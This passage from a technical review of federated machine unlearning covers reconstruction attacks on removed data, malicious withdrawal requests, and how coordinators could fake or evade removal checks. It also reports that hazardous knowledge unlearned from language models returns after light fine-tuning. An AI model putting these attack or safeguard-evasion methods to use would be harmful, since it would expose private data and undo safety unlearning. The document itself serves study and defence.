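$$W = \left(\sum_k S_k + \gamma I\right)^{-1} \sum_k G_k$$

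$W$ is the trained layer. $S_k$ is the sum of $f f^{\top}$ over contributor $k$'s examples, and $G_k$ is the sum of $f y^{\top}$ over the same examples, where $y$ is the correct answer. The small constant $\gamma$ keeps the parameters from becoming too large. Each contributor sends its two sums once. To remove a contributor, the coordinator subtracts that contributor's sums and solves the equation again.

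These sums don't depend on one another, unlike the updates of A, B and C. If each of the three has one example with $f = 1$ and its target as the answer, then, ignoring $\gamma$, the totals are 3 and 12, and the shared number is 12/3 = 4. Without C, the totals are 2 and 3, and the number is 1.5. Joint training eventually settles at 4 with C and at 1.5 without C.

To subtract a leaver's sums, the coordinator must have stored them or get the leaver's help. Otherwise, it can ask the remaining contributors to resend theirs, which takes one round. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 98% accuracy, and its parameters matched those from central retraining to about one part in a billion. Deleting a fifth of the data took about 45 seconds, most of it spent coordinating the 100 contributors.

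This would suit hospitals that can build on a good public image model, but the banks may not find a public model that turns payment records into equally useful numbers. The sums can also reveal something about the data behind them, so the contributors may want to encrypt them and let the coordinator see only the totals. As with FlexOlmo, removing a contributor doesn't remove anything the public model learned from the leaver's data.

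### Whether anyone carried out the removal

All these guarantees depend on the coordinator following the procedure, and a contributor cannot tell from the finished model whether it did. The coordinator could leave out the noise to preserve accuracy and still deliver the model with the certificate. It could also make an honest mistake, such as setting $B$ to 1 for a network without checking, or applying $\varepsilon$ to single records when the contract is for whole contributors.

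*EFU* (2025) criticises existing federated methods for trusting the coordinator to carry out removal requests. It proposes encrypting the updates so that the coordinator cannot recognise a removal and leave it out. This works with methods in which the leaver does the removal itself, such as Halimi and colleagues' gradient ascent, which has no proven bound. The leaver could be more confident that the removal took place, but would still not know how much of its influence remained. With a certified method run by the coordinator, the leaver would know the proven limit on that influence but would need separate evidence that the coordinator had run the method.

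## Preventing a withdrawal from harming those who leave or stay

Even a perfect removal can do harm. If a hospital leaves to protect its patients, comparing the model before and after it leaves can reveal more about them than the original model did. Someone may also request a removal to damage the model, and even an honest withdrawal can leave a remaining contributor with a model that no longer works for it.

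### What two versions of a model reveal

In the example with A, B and C, anyone who knows how the training works and has seen the shared number both before C's withdrawal (3) and after it (1.125) can calculate C's target. The 3 alone does not reveal it. Two rounds bring the shared number three quarters of the way to the average target, so the average was 4 with three contributors and 1.5 with two. The targets added up to 12 before the withdrawal and 3 afterwards, so C's target was 9.

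Exact and certified removal don't prevent this, because the attacker compares the new model with the old one and not with a retrained one.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, did the same with linear regression, which predicts something like income from a weighted sum of a person's details. If $\beta^+$ are the weights before the operator deletes a record $x$ and $\beta^-$ the weights after full retraining, then

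$$C(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = \alpha x$$

$C$ is a table of how the details vary together in the training data, which an attacker can estimate from public records of similar people. $\alpha$ is a single unknown number. Multiplying $C$ by the change in the weights therefore gives the deleted record, except for its scale. The attacker can find the scale from the constant 1 that such models usually add to every record. If the multiplication gives 120 for age and 2 for the constant, the scale is 2 and the person was 60.

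On US census data from three states, this attack recovered deleted records almost perfectly. A standard membership inference attack on the same kind of model did little better than guessing, so the model was fairly safe before anyone withdrew.

The attack also works when the operator trains only a last layer on top of a frozen public model, as in the exact subtraction method of Quan and colleagues. The risk is greatest when patients withdraw one at a time. If a whole hospital leaves, the multiplication gives only a weighted sum of all its records, and one patient's record should be much harder to extract from that sum.

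Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, tried to reconstruct deleted images from neural networks. They used the difference between the model's parameters before and after removal to estimate the deleted image's gradient, the direction in which that image would push the parameters. They then adjusted an artificial image until its gradient pointed the same way. The result often showed a recognisable object after a quick approximate removal. It usually didn't after full retraining, because randomness in training also changes the parameters, but some images became recognisable when the training set had only eight images. When the operator removed 128 images together by the approximate method, a few were still partly recognisable.

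People who can only query the model can also learn about the removed data. Hu and colleagues prepared ten test images per category that the old model classified very confidently, then checked for which category the new model's confidence had fallen most. When the operator had removed half of one category's images, they identified the category in all ten cases after approximate removal and in seven after retraining. A rival that uses a shared fraud service might learn this way which kind of payment the departing bank knew most about.

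### Attacks in federated learning

If the leaver does the removal itself, for example by gradient ascent, a federated coordinator has not only two versions of the model but also an update that the leaver calculated from exactly the data it wants to protect. In *DRAUN*, Lamri, Alam and colleagues (2025) reconstructed images from such updates in a simulation with 100 contributors. They assumed that the coordinator follows the rules but tries to learn about contributors' data, and that it knows the images' labels.

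A reconstruction identical to the original image scores 1. Reconstructions of single CIFAR-10 images averaged 0.84 against the gradient ascent method of Halimi and colleagues, and 0.61 and 0.64 against two methods that mix the removed data with retained data. Hu and colleagues' attack scored about zero against those two methods. The coordinator can reconstruct images without knowing which removal method the leaver used. Reconstructions get worse when the leaver removes several images at once, and were already noisy with four CIFAR-100 images.

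The coordinator's archive may be an even larger risk. *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes an attack for cases where a whole contributor is removed. The attack gives 90% of the weight to the leaver's stored updates from the original training and only 10% to the difference between the old and new models, because the others' data also affect that difference. The archive, which some removal methods need, can therefore expose the leaver even before the removal.

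Evidence that data was removed can also reveal the data itself. *Verifiably Forgotten?* (2025) reconstructs removed samples from differences in gradients, even in a test that removed 1,000 samples. An auditor who receives such differences as proof should therefore be someone the departing contributor would trust with the data.

These tests mostly use small images and small models, and a company's transaction records might be harder to recover. But attacks are improving. *ReTrace*, a 2026 attack, recovered up to 73.1% of individual removed examples, outperformed both 2024 attacks, and also worked on text. The largest model it attacked was DistilBERT, a small language model by current standards.

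### Reducing the exposure, and what it costs

The coordinator can process several withdrawals together. If B and C leave at once, an observer learns that their targets add up to 12 but not that they were 3 and 9. B can work out C's target by subtracting its own, so batching protects leavers from outsiders better than from one another. Batching also delays withdrawals. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) notes that the GDPR allows one month to act on an erasure request, with up to two more for complex cases. A monthly release would suit a hospital network with many patient requests, but in a group of five banks, a departing bank could wait years for a second to leave.

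A small consortium can instead release the corrected model together with other changes, such as training on new data. Hu and colleagues' own figures support this. They considered a reconstruction too blurred to be useful at a score of 0.50 or more, and tested three defences:

| Defence | Blurring of the reconstruction | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise (the most effective level) | 0.49 | −7% |
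| Deleting 90% of the parameters | 0.56 | −41% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 extra examples | 0.50 | +17% |

The paper concludes that all three defences heavily reduce accuracy, but its result for fine-tuning doesn't match that. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate blurred the images further, to 0.56, and still left accuracy 6% higher. An attacker who knew about the extra training might do better, so fine-tuning is an easy precaution but doesn't guarantee protection.

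Restricting access to old versions works well for a hosted service, whose users never hold the parameters. In a federated project, the remaining contributors already have the old model, and they need the new one in order to retrain it. Even if they have promised to delete old copies, the leaver should assume that any of them could compare the two models. Withholding the old model may not hide everything from outsiders either. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents attacks that aim to infer, from the new model's parameters, which categories the operator removed.

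Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which puts a proven limit on what an attacker can learn if it covers all the versions of the model the attacker might compare. Hiding one whole bank among five takes too much noise, but hiding single records takes much less and covers the most dangerous case, a patient who withdraws alone. When the leaver calculates its own updates, encrypting them so that the coordinator sees only the combined update, as in *EFU*, should make an attack like DRAUN much harder.

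### When a deletion exposes someone who stayed

Five hospitals have average waiting times of 2, 4, 7, 9 and 12 weeks and publish the median, 7. The hospital with the 12-week average then leaves. When the number of hospitals is even, they publish the lower of the two middle values, so the new figure is 4, which is the exact average of a hospital that stayed and had not asked for any change.

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, use a median like this as their simplest example and then describe a deliberate attack. The operator counts how many times each item occurs and publishes roughly how many of those counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. An attacker contributes many copies of every item, always a multiple of three, and then withdraws two copies of one item, which leaves a remainder of 1. If an honest participant also holds that item,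 the remainder is 2 and the published number goes up by one. By repeating this for different groups of items, the attacker can reconstruct what the others hold.

In a refined version of the attack, someone who controls only a few records can recover almost all of the dataset, however large it is. This works against any operator that retrains perfectly after every deletion, although the same task is safe if the operator publishes the result only once. Cohen and colleagues designed the task to show that this can happen, and nothing suggests that an ordinary fraud model leaks this much. Still, a consortium has good reason not to publish a new model after each small deletion request from the same contributor.

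### Requests meant to do damage

Hu and colleagues describe three older ways to abuse a removal request:

- Someone contributes data designed to make a quick removal too inaccurate, so that the operator has to retrain the whole model.
- Someone contributes harmful records along with others that cancel their effect, then withdraws the second group. The model trained on what remains makes the mistake the attacker wanted.
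- Someone alters the data it submits for removal, so that the model loses more than it ever learned from them.

Retraining doesn't protect against the second method, because the harmful records are still in the training data. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) found that an attacker doesn't have to alter its data after training, because removing the original, apparently harmless records can also damage a model.

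*FedMUA* (2025) found that one contributor in federated learning could misuse removal requests needing only the ability to query the shared model, and that existing federated methods were not robust against this. In its tests, malicious contributors sent much larger updates than the others in the first rounds, so it proposes looking for such updates and shrinking them as a defence.

In *FedShard*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues simulated a simpler attack in which contributors join, train the model and then demand removal. The attack did the intended damage to none of the remaining contributors after retraining, but to between 21% and 29% of them after approximate removal. According to the extended version, *FedShard* (2025), 16 of the 64 contributors left, and they had held different categories of images from the other 48. The experiment therefore shows how much damage removing a quarter of the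 contributors can do, but not that an attacker can aim it at a chosen victim whose data is similar to the attacker's own.

The attackers in this test didn't have to falsify anything. Sixteen honest contributors leaving on the same day would have caused the same damage, so a coordinator has to limit the damage any request can do rather than rely on detecting bad intentions.

The first step is to authenticate the withdrawal request. Nguyen and colleagues propose a shared log that records signed requests and digital fingerprints of the updates and saved models. If the training data were also fingerprinted before training, the coordinator could check that a leaver is withdrawing the data it contributed and not an altered version. The coordinator cannot tell from a signature why a party is leaving. The contract must also specify who may sign for the bank after a takeover.

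The coordinator can limit how far a removal may move the model, but a fixed limit also restricts honest leavers. In the example with A, B and C, a limit of 1 would allow only B to leave properly. It would be better to use the limit to decide when a removal needs more scrutiny. If a quick correction exceeds it, the coordinator retrains the model instead and looks more closely at what the leaver contributed.

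The remaining defence is to test the new model before anyone uses it. General accuracy tests will miss the cancelling-records attack, which may affect only one kind of input. The banks would need a separate test set of cases that an attacker would want misjudged, such as large transfers to new accounts.

### Why the loss is uneven

Nine hospitals remain in a project after a children's hospital has left. Eight are general hospitals with 10,000 test scans each, and the ninth is another children's hospital with 2,000.

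| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Eight general hospitals | 90% | 90% |
| Remaining children's hospital | 88% | 70% |
| All 82,000 scans | 90.0% | 89.5% |

The overall figure falls by half a percentage point, which a coordinator could easily attribute to chance, but wrong results at the children's hospital rise from 240 to 600.

Part of this loss may be unavoidable. If a model retrained without the leaver would reach 80% on children's scans, the hospital loses 8 points because the leaver's scans are gone and another 10 because the removal method did extra damage. The others can recover the 10 points by retraining, but they would need more children's scans to recover the 8.

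*Beyond Right to be Forgotten* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measures the harm to each remaining contributor $i$ as the change in error on their data, $Q_i = f_i(w) - f_i(w^o)$, where $f_i(w)$ is the new model's error and $f_i(w^o)$ is the old model's. Contributors whose data resembled the leaver's lost the most, up to 13.34%. In the paper's method, the coordinator pays the remaining contributors, each at a different rate, to use more of their data in the removal. This reduced the worst loss by 10.05% in tests on news texts and pictures.

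Nguyen and colleagues want a removal to preserve the remaining parties' contributions, a goal they call "exclusivity". Even an exact removal can change those parties' influence, so exclusivity can't require that influence to stay the same. When C leaves, for example, A's influence changes from −1.5 to −1.125. It is more realistic to promise that nobody ends up much worse off than with a retrained model.

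### A study of fairness in federated removal

Wen and colleagues' study, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, defines two kinds of fairness. Efficiency fairness means that removing a contributor should take an amount of computing in line with its contribution. Performance fairness means that the loss of accuracy on a contributor's data should match how unusual those data are among the parties that remain. They measure it with

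$$M_p = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c} (\tilde x_c + \tilde y_c)\left(\frac{1}{\tilde x_c} + \frac{1}{\tilde y_c}\right)$$

Here $\tilde x_c$ is the loss of accuracy on contributor $c$'s data and $\tilde y_c$ is the distance to the most similar remaining contributor, both rescaled to run from about 0 to 1. The sum covers all contributors, including those who leave. If both values are 0.5, the term is 4, the lowest possible. If the loss is 0.8 and the distance is 0.2, the term is 6.25. A contributor that stays has a distance of zero because its own data remain, so it should lose as little accuracy as possible.

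FedShard trains small groups of contributors separately and merges them in stages until everyone is in one group. When a contributor leaves, the coordinator retrains only the groups that included them, one at each stage. With 512 contributors merging in pairs, there are nine stages.

The table shows their results for 512 contributors on CIFAR-10. RapidRetrain and FedRecovery, like FedEraser, are approximate methods, and lower scores are fairer.

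| Method | Average time | Unfairness of cost | Unfairness of loss, data differ | Unfairness of loss, data alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 13,459 s | 76 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| FATS | 8,404 s | 1,082 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| FedShard | 3,361 s | 11 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| FedEraser | 4,167 s | 41 | 9.8 | 33.3 |
| RapidRetrain | 4,645 s | 39 | 9.2 | 33.9 |
| FedRecovery | 17 s | 36 | 19.1 | 37.1 |

FATS scores badly on computation because removing an early participant takes far more retraining than removing a late one. The approximate methods distribute the losses least fairly when participants' data are alike, which is a problem for the five banks because their records are so similar.

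The scores don't show how many points of accuracy anyone lost. The rescaling stretches even small differences over the whole range, which may exaggerate the last column. The distance measure is also crude because it compares only how far each contributor's update points away from the average update, so two contributors whose updates differ from the average in opposite directions can count as identical.

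Wen and colleagues also tested whether one departure leads to others. They split the image categories between two groups of 48 and 16 contributors, then removed five contributors from the smaller group. Each remaining simulated contributor left too if its loss of accuracy plus the burden of helping with the removal exceeded the accuracy it would give up by leaving. None left after full retraining, FATS or FedShard. Some left after the approximate removals, and more did so when the contributors' data were more alike. Real companies have contracts and other reasons to stay, so the result is better evidence about the removal methods than about how consortia break up.

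FedShard helps much less when there are few contributors. With 32, it was only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as retraining. It may also leave a slight trace of the leaver, because the coordinator keeps the groups and numbers of rounds it chose based partly on the leaver's updates. For five banks, ordinary retraining is simpler and about as fair.

### How to handle a request

A consortium can reduce all these risks by always following the same steps.

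1. Authenticate the request. Check the signature, the signatory's authority and the fingerprints of the data, and record the date, because a legal deadline may already be running.
2. Freeze releases. Stop training on the leaver's data, send out no new versions, and restrict access to the archived updates. If the old model is itself unlawful or dangerous, take it out of service or put a filter in front of it.
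3. Estimate the effect on each member. Train a small version of the model with and without the leaver, and have every remaining member test both on its own data. A member that stands to lose a great deal can then look for replacement data or negotiate compensation. Its loss is no reason to refuse a lawful withdrawal.
4. Remove the contribution, together with any others that are due. Retrain if possible. If the coordinator uses a quick correction, it should set the alarm limit beforehand.
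5. Test per member. Each one reports its own accuracy before and after, so that the average can't hide a large loss. Agree in advance on a drop that stops the release, for example three points more than the estimate from step 3. Run the special cases for attacks as well.
6. Release one new version, ideally combined with other planned training, and have every member replace its old copies. The coordinator may need a sealed backup in case the request proves fraudulent. The contract should set a date for destroying it, since it still contains everything the leaver asked the others to remove.

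## Checking that the influence is gone

After a bank leaves the fraud project, the coordinator writes that it has removed the bank's influence. The letter may be wrong because the coordinator skipped the agreed procedure, or because it followed a procedure that doesn't work. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish these failures in VeriFUL, their framework for verifying federated removal. They call a removal "correct" if the coordinator carried out the agreed steps and "complete" if no influence remains.

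A coordinator can carry out a removal procedure correctly and still leave some of the contributor's influence in the model. In the earlier example, subtracting C's stored updates could give 0.33 instead of 1.125. A coordinator could also skip the removal entirely, and no test would detect this if the contribution was ordinary enough. A departing contributor therefore wants evidence about both the procedure and the model, which different people can supply.

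| Check | Evidence about | Who can run it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a retrained model | The model | Remaining contributors and the leaver | Everyone's remaining data, the leaver's records and enough computing to train again |
| Membership test | The model | The leaver, or an auditor it trusts with its records | The model's confidence in its answers, and some comparison models |
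| Planted mark | The model | The leaver alone | Ordinary answers from the model |
| Hashed log | The procedure | An auditor and the remaining contributors | Stored updates and models, plus each contributor's data for its own steps |
| Secure hardware | The procedure | Anyone | A signed report from the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The procedure | Anyone | The proof and earlier commitments to the data |

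VeriFUL covers similar kinds of evidence but rates their overhead and strength only in words such as "high" and "moderate". Nguyen and colleagues did not measure overhead, so the framework is more useful as a list of questions for the contract than for estimating overhead. One of its five goals, reversibility, also conflicts with a withdrawal, because to restore the old model on request, the coordinator has to keep the means to rebuild what the leaver wanted removed.

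### Comparison with a retrained model

The most direct test compares how well the corrected model performs on the leaver's records with how well several models retrained without those records do. The test uses several because retraining gives a slightly different model each time. Suppose the original model classified 87% of the leaver's training images correctly, and three retrained models classify 76.1%, 76.8% and 77.5% correctly. A corrected model that scores 77% is within the retrained models' range, but one that scores 81% probably still carries some of the leaver's influence.

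A corrected model that scored 40% on the leaver's images would also be wrong. A retrained model learns a good deal about those images from the remaining contributors' images, so a much lower score means that the operator has damaged the corrected model's performance on them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest treating a large fall in performance on the leaver's data, for example more than 90%, as a sign of complete removal. An honestly retrained model would fail that test here, because its accuracy falls by only about 12%. A contract should require the corrected model to match the retrained models, not to show the largest possible drop.

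If the consortium has a full-size retrained model, it should simply use it, so this comparison belongs mainly in a small pilot.

### Membership tests

Two models can get the same number of answers right and still treat the leaver's records differently. Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on, and membership tests look for this. The tester takes the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct answer and converts it into a score, $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It then compares that score with the scores of other models, some trained with the record and some without:

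$$\Lambda = \log \mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2) - \log \mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)$$

$\mathcal{N}$ is the bell curve fitted to each group's scores. Suppose models that trained on a particular payment score 5 on average, models that didn't score 2 on average, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If the corrected model is 99% sure of the right answer, its score is 4.6, which is about 27 times as likely for a model that trained on the payment as for one that didn't. One such result could be chance, so the tester adds up $\Lambda$ over many records.

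A contributor that plans ahead can check for remaining influence without training comparison models. For example, a hospital can set aside a random tenth of its scans before training starts and keep them out of training. After the removal, the hospital checks whether the model is more confident about the scans it contributed than about the ones it kept back. It should run the same test on the model from before the removal. If that model shows no difference either, the test can't detect the influence, so passing it isn't evidence that the influence is gone.

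Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use membership tests to audit a removal method as a whole. They divide the removable data into batches. In each run they train on a random half of the batches, apply the method to remove them, and guess from the resulting model which batches it had trained on. If they guess much better than chance, the method's $\varepsilon$ (the limit in certified removal on how well anyone can tell the result from retraining) can't be small. The audit gives a minimum value for $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence. On CIFAR-100, with randomly chosen data to remove, they found:

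| Method | Minimum $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Certified noisy fine-tuning | About 0 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the retained data only | 81.5 |
| Curvature-based correction | 142.5 |

An $\varepsilon$ of 10 is already a very weak guarantee, so the last three methods gave almost no protection. The curvature-based correction has a proof, but only for convex models, and this network wasn't convex. A supplier could have cited the proof in good faith even though it didn't apply.

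The audit can disprove a claim of removal but can't confirm one, because a low result is much weaker evidence than a high one. The minimum stayed near 0 for Koloskova's certified method even with its target set as high as 100,000, which would guarantee nothing. Either the method does far better than its target or the audit misses a lot. Gradient ascent scored only 0.17 on a language model trained on Shakespeare, compared with 79.5 on the images.

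An audit also takes many runs. Even for the uncertified methods, the researchers trained a model and removed data from it about 60 times. At a month per run, the drug companies in the AISB Network would need five years, so they would have to audit a small version of their model instead. They would then know whether the method can work, but not whether the coordinator used it on the real model.

### Planted marks

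A departing contributor with no access to comparison models can plant a mark in its own data before training. A bank might invent 200 payments with an odd combination of details and label them all as fraud. If the shared model learns from them, it will flag other payments with the same combination. When the bank leaves, it asks the coordinator to remove all of its influence, then sends the new model some fresh marked payments and counts how many the model flags.

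Suppose the mark triggers 80% of the time if the bank's data are still in the model and 10% of the time if they are gone. The bank sends ten queries and declares failure if five or more trigger. The two possible errors are

$$P(\text{retained data pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{10-k} \approx 0.6\%$$

$$P(\text{removed data fail}) = \sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.2\%$$

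These are very good odds for ten queries, but they assume that the answers are independent, meaning that one answer helps predict the next only by indicating whether the bank's data remain. If the ten payments are nearly identical, the model will probably treat them all alike. In the extreme case, the ten queries amount to one, and a model that still has the data passes 20% of the time. If the queries behave like five identical pairs, it passes about 6% of the time. The bank should therefore vary everything about the payments except the mark.

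The contributor also has to know both trigger rates. It can measure the 80% rate on the old model, but to measure the 10% rate it needs a model that never saw the mark, such as a version from before the contributor joined. A removal that only weakens the mark will often pass the test. If the mark still triggers 40% of the time, the model passes 63% of such tests.

Marks are very reliable for detecting a coordinator that does nothing. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tried one such test, Athena, on images. For an unchanged CIFAR-10 model, the test had about a 5 in 100 quintillion chance of wrongly accepting the removal.

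However, a coordinator that finds the mark can defeat the test. It can train the model to ignore that one combination of details, so that the invented payments no longer have any effect but the bank's millions of real ones still do. In federated learning the coordinator never sees the training records, which helps to keep the mark secret, but on a hosted service it sees the test queries, which contain the mark. If the bank has a copy of the model, it should test that copy on its own computers. Otherwise it can plant several marks and use each only once.

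Marks can also disappear by accident. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that pruning a model (deleting some of its parameters) or fine-tuning it undermines this kind of check. Many removal methods end with a few rounds of repair, which is a form of fine-tuning. A mark that still triggers is therefore strong evidence that the coordinator has not removed the bank's influence, but a mark that has stopped triggering is only weak evidence that everything else the bank contributed is gone.

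The other contributors may object to any marks. A mark with false labels is a backdoor, and a real customer's payment that happened to match it would be blocked. The contract should explicitly allow marks, limit their number and require a neutral party to keep a sealed list of them.

### Removed knowledge that comes back

A model can pass all these tests right after the removal and fail them after some harmless training. The backdoor in Li and colleagues' image network returned in this way. Similarly, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning a language model on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge that developers had removed from it.

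Deeb and Roger (2024) ruled out the possibility that the model just relearns the material. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, they fine-tuned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on other removed facts that could not be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so the information must still have been in the parameters, and the removal had only made it harder to reach.

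Newer results suggest that removed knowledge is harder to restore when a new model is trained from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered texts about biological threats out of the training data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models that had the knowledge removed after training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, applied a standard unlearning method to a model and then trained a new, randomly initialised model to imitate it. The removed knowledge was much harder to restore in the new model than in the original.

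These experiments removed knowledge of subjects, such as dangerous viruses, and the influence of a contributor, such as a newspaper, may behave differently. They do suggest a useful test for anyone who has the parameters. The leaver divides its records into two halves that can't be inferred from each other. It briefly fine-tunes the corrected model and one retrained without those records on the first half, then compares them on the second. If the corrected model improves much more, it probably still contained information from the leaver's records. For a consortium like AISB, whose members all fine-tune their own copies, whether fine-tuning can restore the influence matters more than how the model behaves when it is delivered.

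### Evidence about the procedure

To check the procedure, the leaver needs records that the coordinator can't rewrite later. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one number in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same code. If the coordinator sends everyone the hash of each update and each shared model when it is produced, it can't replace any of them afterwards without someone noticing. The shared log that Nguyen and colleagues propose would hold only these hashes, with the encrypted files stored elsewhere.

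Hashes prove that a record is unchanged, but the record may have been false from the start. An auditor therefore has to repeat some of the rounds. If the coordinator cheated in 5 of 100 rounds and the auditor repeats 20 at random, the auditor has a 68% chance of picking at least one of the five.

In a federated project, the auditor can repeat the averaging, but only the contributors can repeat the local training, because nobody else has their data. Retraining therefore involves the four remaining banks, which know whether they took part in a new run and which model it started from. Each can sign a statement with the hash of the starting model and the rounds it trained in. A coordinator that secretly kept the old model would need all four to lie. They might be tempted to, since the old model may be better, so a leaver that has become their competitor could insist on an outside observer for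 a few rounds.

If the removal is checked with secure hardware, the leaver has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. The processor runs the removal in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't look into, and signs a report of which program it loaded. This adds little time, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the report doesn't prove the program ran to the end without interference, that data can leak from such chips, and that most have too little protected memory for a large model. Nvidia's data-centre processors have offered a similar mode since the H100, which should ease the memory problem.

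A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. It proves mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing anything about the data used. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to retraining. The developer commits to its dataset by publishing a code that fixes the contents without revealing them. Each record has a bit, 1 for "use" or 0 for "removed", which the calculation applies in every training step. After a withdrawal, the developer changes the withdrawn records' bits to 0, retrains, and proves that the new model follows from the committed data and the new bits. Outsiders don't learn which records were removed or how many. The method is designed for one developer that holds all the data, and the paper describes federated training only as an extension.

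None of this evidence covers data outside the records. If the developer has a second copy of the bank's payments under another name, or starts from a public model that was already trained on them, the bank's influence may remain even though the developer can prove that it followed the procedure perfectly.

### VerFU and PrivEraserVerify

Two federated systems from 2026 let departing contributors check for themselves that their influence is gone. Xu, Jiang and colleagues present one of them, VerFU, in *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026). It is for networks in which drones coordinate training among vehicles, cameras and phones. These devices come and go, and they have no reason to trust a third party's server.

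VerFU relies on hashes that can be combined. A simplified version is $h(v) = 2^v$. Then $h(5)/h(3) = 32/8 = 4$, which is $h(2)$, so dividing hashes corresponds to subtracting the numbers behind them. The real version works the same way but makes it infeasible to work back from the hash to the number. The check has three steps:

1. Each device commits to a hash. For devices that stay, it is the hash of their new update. For the leaver, it is the hash of the sum of all its past updates.
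2. The devices send the same quantities in encrypted form. The server adds up the new updates, subtracts the leaver's sum and sends back the result, without being able to read any of them.
3. The devices reveal their hashes. The leaver combines them and checks that they match the hash of the server's result.

If the server leaves out part of the subtraction, the hashes don't match. But the leaver can verify only that the subtraction was correct. Suppose C leaves the three-party example in round three, when the number stands at 3. A and B send −1.5 and 0, and C's past updates add up to 8, so the server should return −9.5, and C can confirm that it did. VerFU divides this by three and adds the result to 3, which gives −0.17. Three rounds of training without C would have given 1.31. The model still contains A's and B's reactions to C, even though the server subtracted correctly.

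VerFU also assumes that the devices are honest. The departing device supplies the total of its own contributions, and the protocol as described doesn't check that total against the earlier rounds, so a malicious device could have the server subtract something it never contributed. All the devices share the same decryption key, so any device that gave the key to the server would expose everyone's updates.

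Xu and colleagues simulated 500 devices with a small image network. They compared the time for verification with two other approaches:

| Method | Handwritten digits | Letters and digits |
|---|---|---|
| VerFU | 11.5 s | 12.1 s |
| Repeating logged training steps | 104 s | 1,138 s |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | 1,831 s | 24,747 s |

The comparison makes VerFU look better than it should, because VerFU verifies one subtraction while the other two verify training. The leaver's check needs under a kilobyte of traffic. The encryption that keeps the updates private adds far more overhead, taking up most of the roughly 2,000 seconds each device spends and raising traffic from about 6 to 74 megabytes.

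*PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, Islam and Yeafi, 2026) checks the model rather than the arithmetic. Each contributor hides a "fingerprint", a slight distortion, in its updates. After the removal, the contributor queries the model with marked data and accepts the result if the fingerprint's effect is below a threshold. The fingerprint is another form of planted mark, so the check depends on the coordinator not finding it.

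The removal itself was 1.8 to 3.1 times faster than retraining, and 4 to 8% faster than FedEraser. As printed, the algorithm drops the leaver's stored updates, adds noise to everyone else's and replays them. Apart from the noise, this is the shortcut that gave 0.5 instead of 1.125 in the three-party example. The noise lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on how much was added, but Goswami and colleagues give no $\varepsilon$ for the privacy guarantee they claim.

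They report that verification succeeded on all three datasets, but they didn't time the check. They also tested only a server that had removed the contribution, not one that had skipped the removal or erased only the fingerprint, so the false-pass rate is unknown. A departing contributor therefore shouldn't rely on the check when dealing with a coordinator it distrusts.

### Why the weights alone prove nothing

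Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no one can establish that a contributor's influence is gone by inspecting a model's parameters, because training with or without the contributor's data can produce the same parameters.

In the three-party example, the shared number was 3 after two rounds with A, B and C. B's own target is also 3, so B could reach practically the same number by training alone for long enough. Someone shown only the 3 therefore can't tell whether C took part.

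For neural networks, the argument rests on how training averages examples. Each step uses a batch of $b$ examples and moves the parameters by the average of what the examples call for. If $\bar g$ is that average, $\mu$ the average over all possible examples and $\sigma^2$ their spread, then

$$P\left(\lVert \bar g - \mu \rVert \ge \epsilon\right) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small distance. The larger the batch, the closer its average is likely to be to $\mu$, so two large batches with no example in common can move the model almost identically. A developer could go through its training log, replace each batch that contains the leaver's records with a similar one that doesn't, and present the old model as a retrained one. Thudi and colleagues tested such replacements on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, the replacement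 steps produced parameters that differed from the recorded ones by only about 0.000001.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that removal depends on the procedure used and can't be verified from the resulting model alone. Comparing a corrected model's parameters with a retrained one's therefore doesn't prove removal, and even a complete training log isn't enough if the developer could have edited it. According to the paper, the developer has to use an algorithm that outsiders can audit while it runs.

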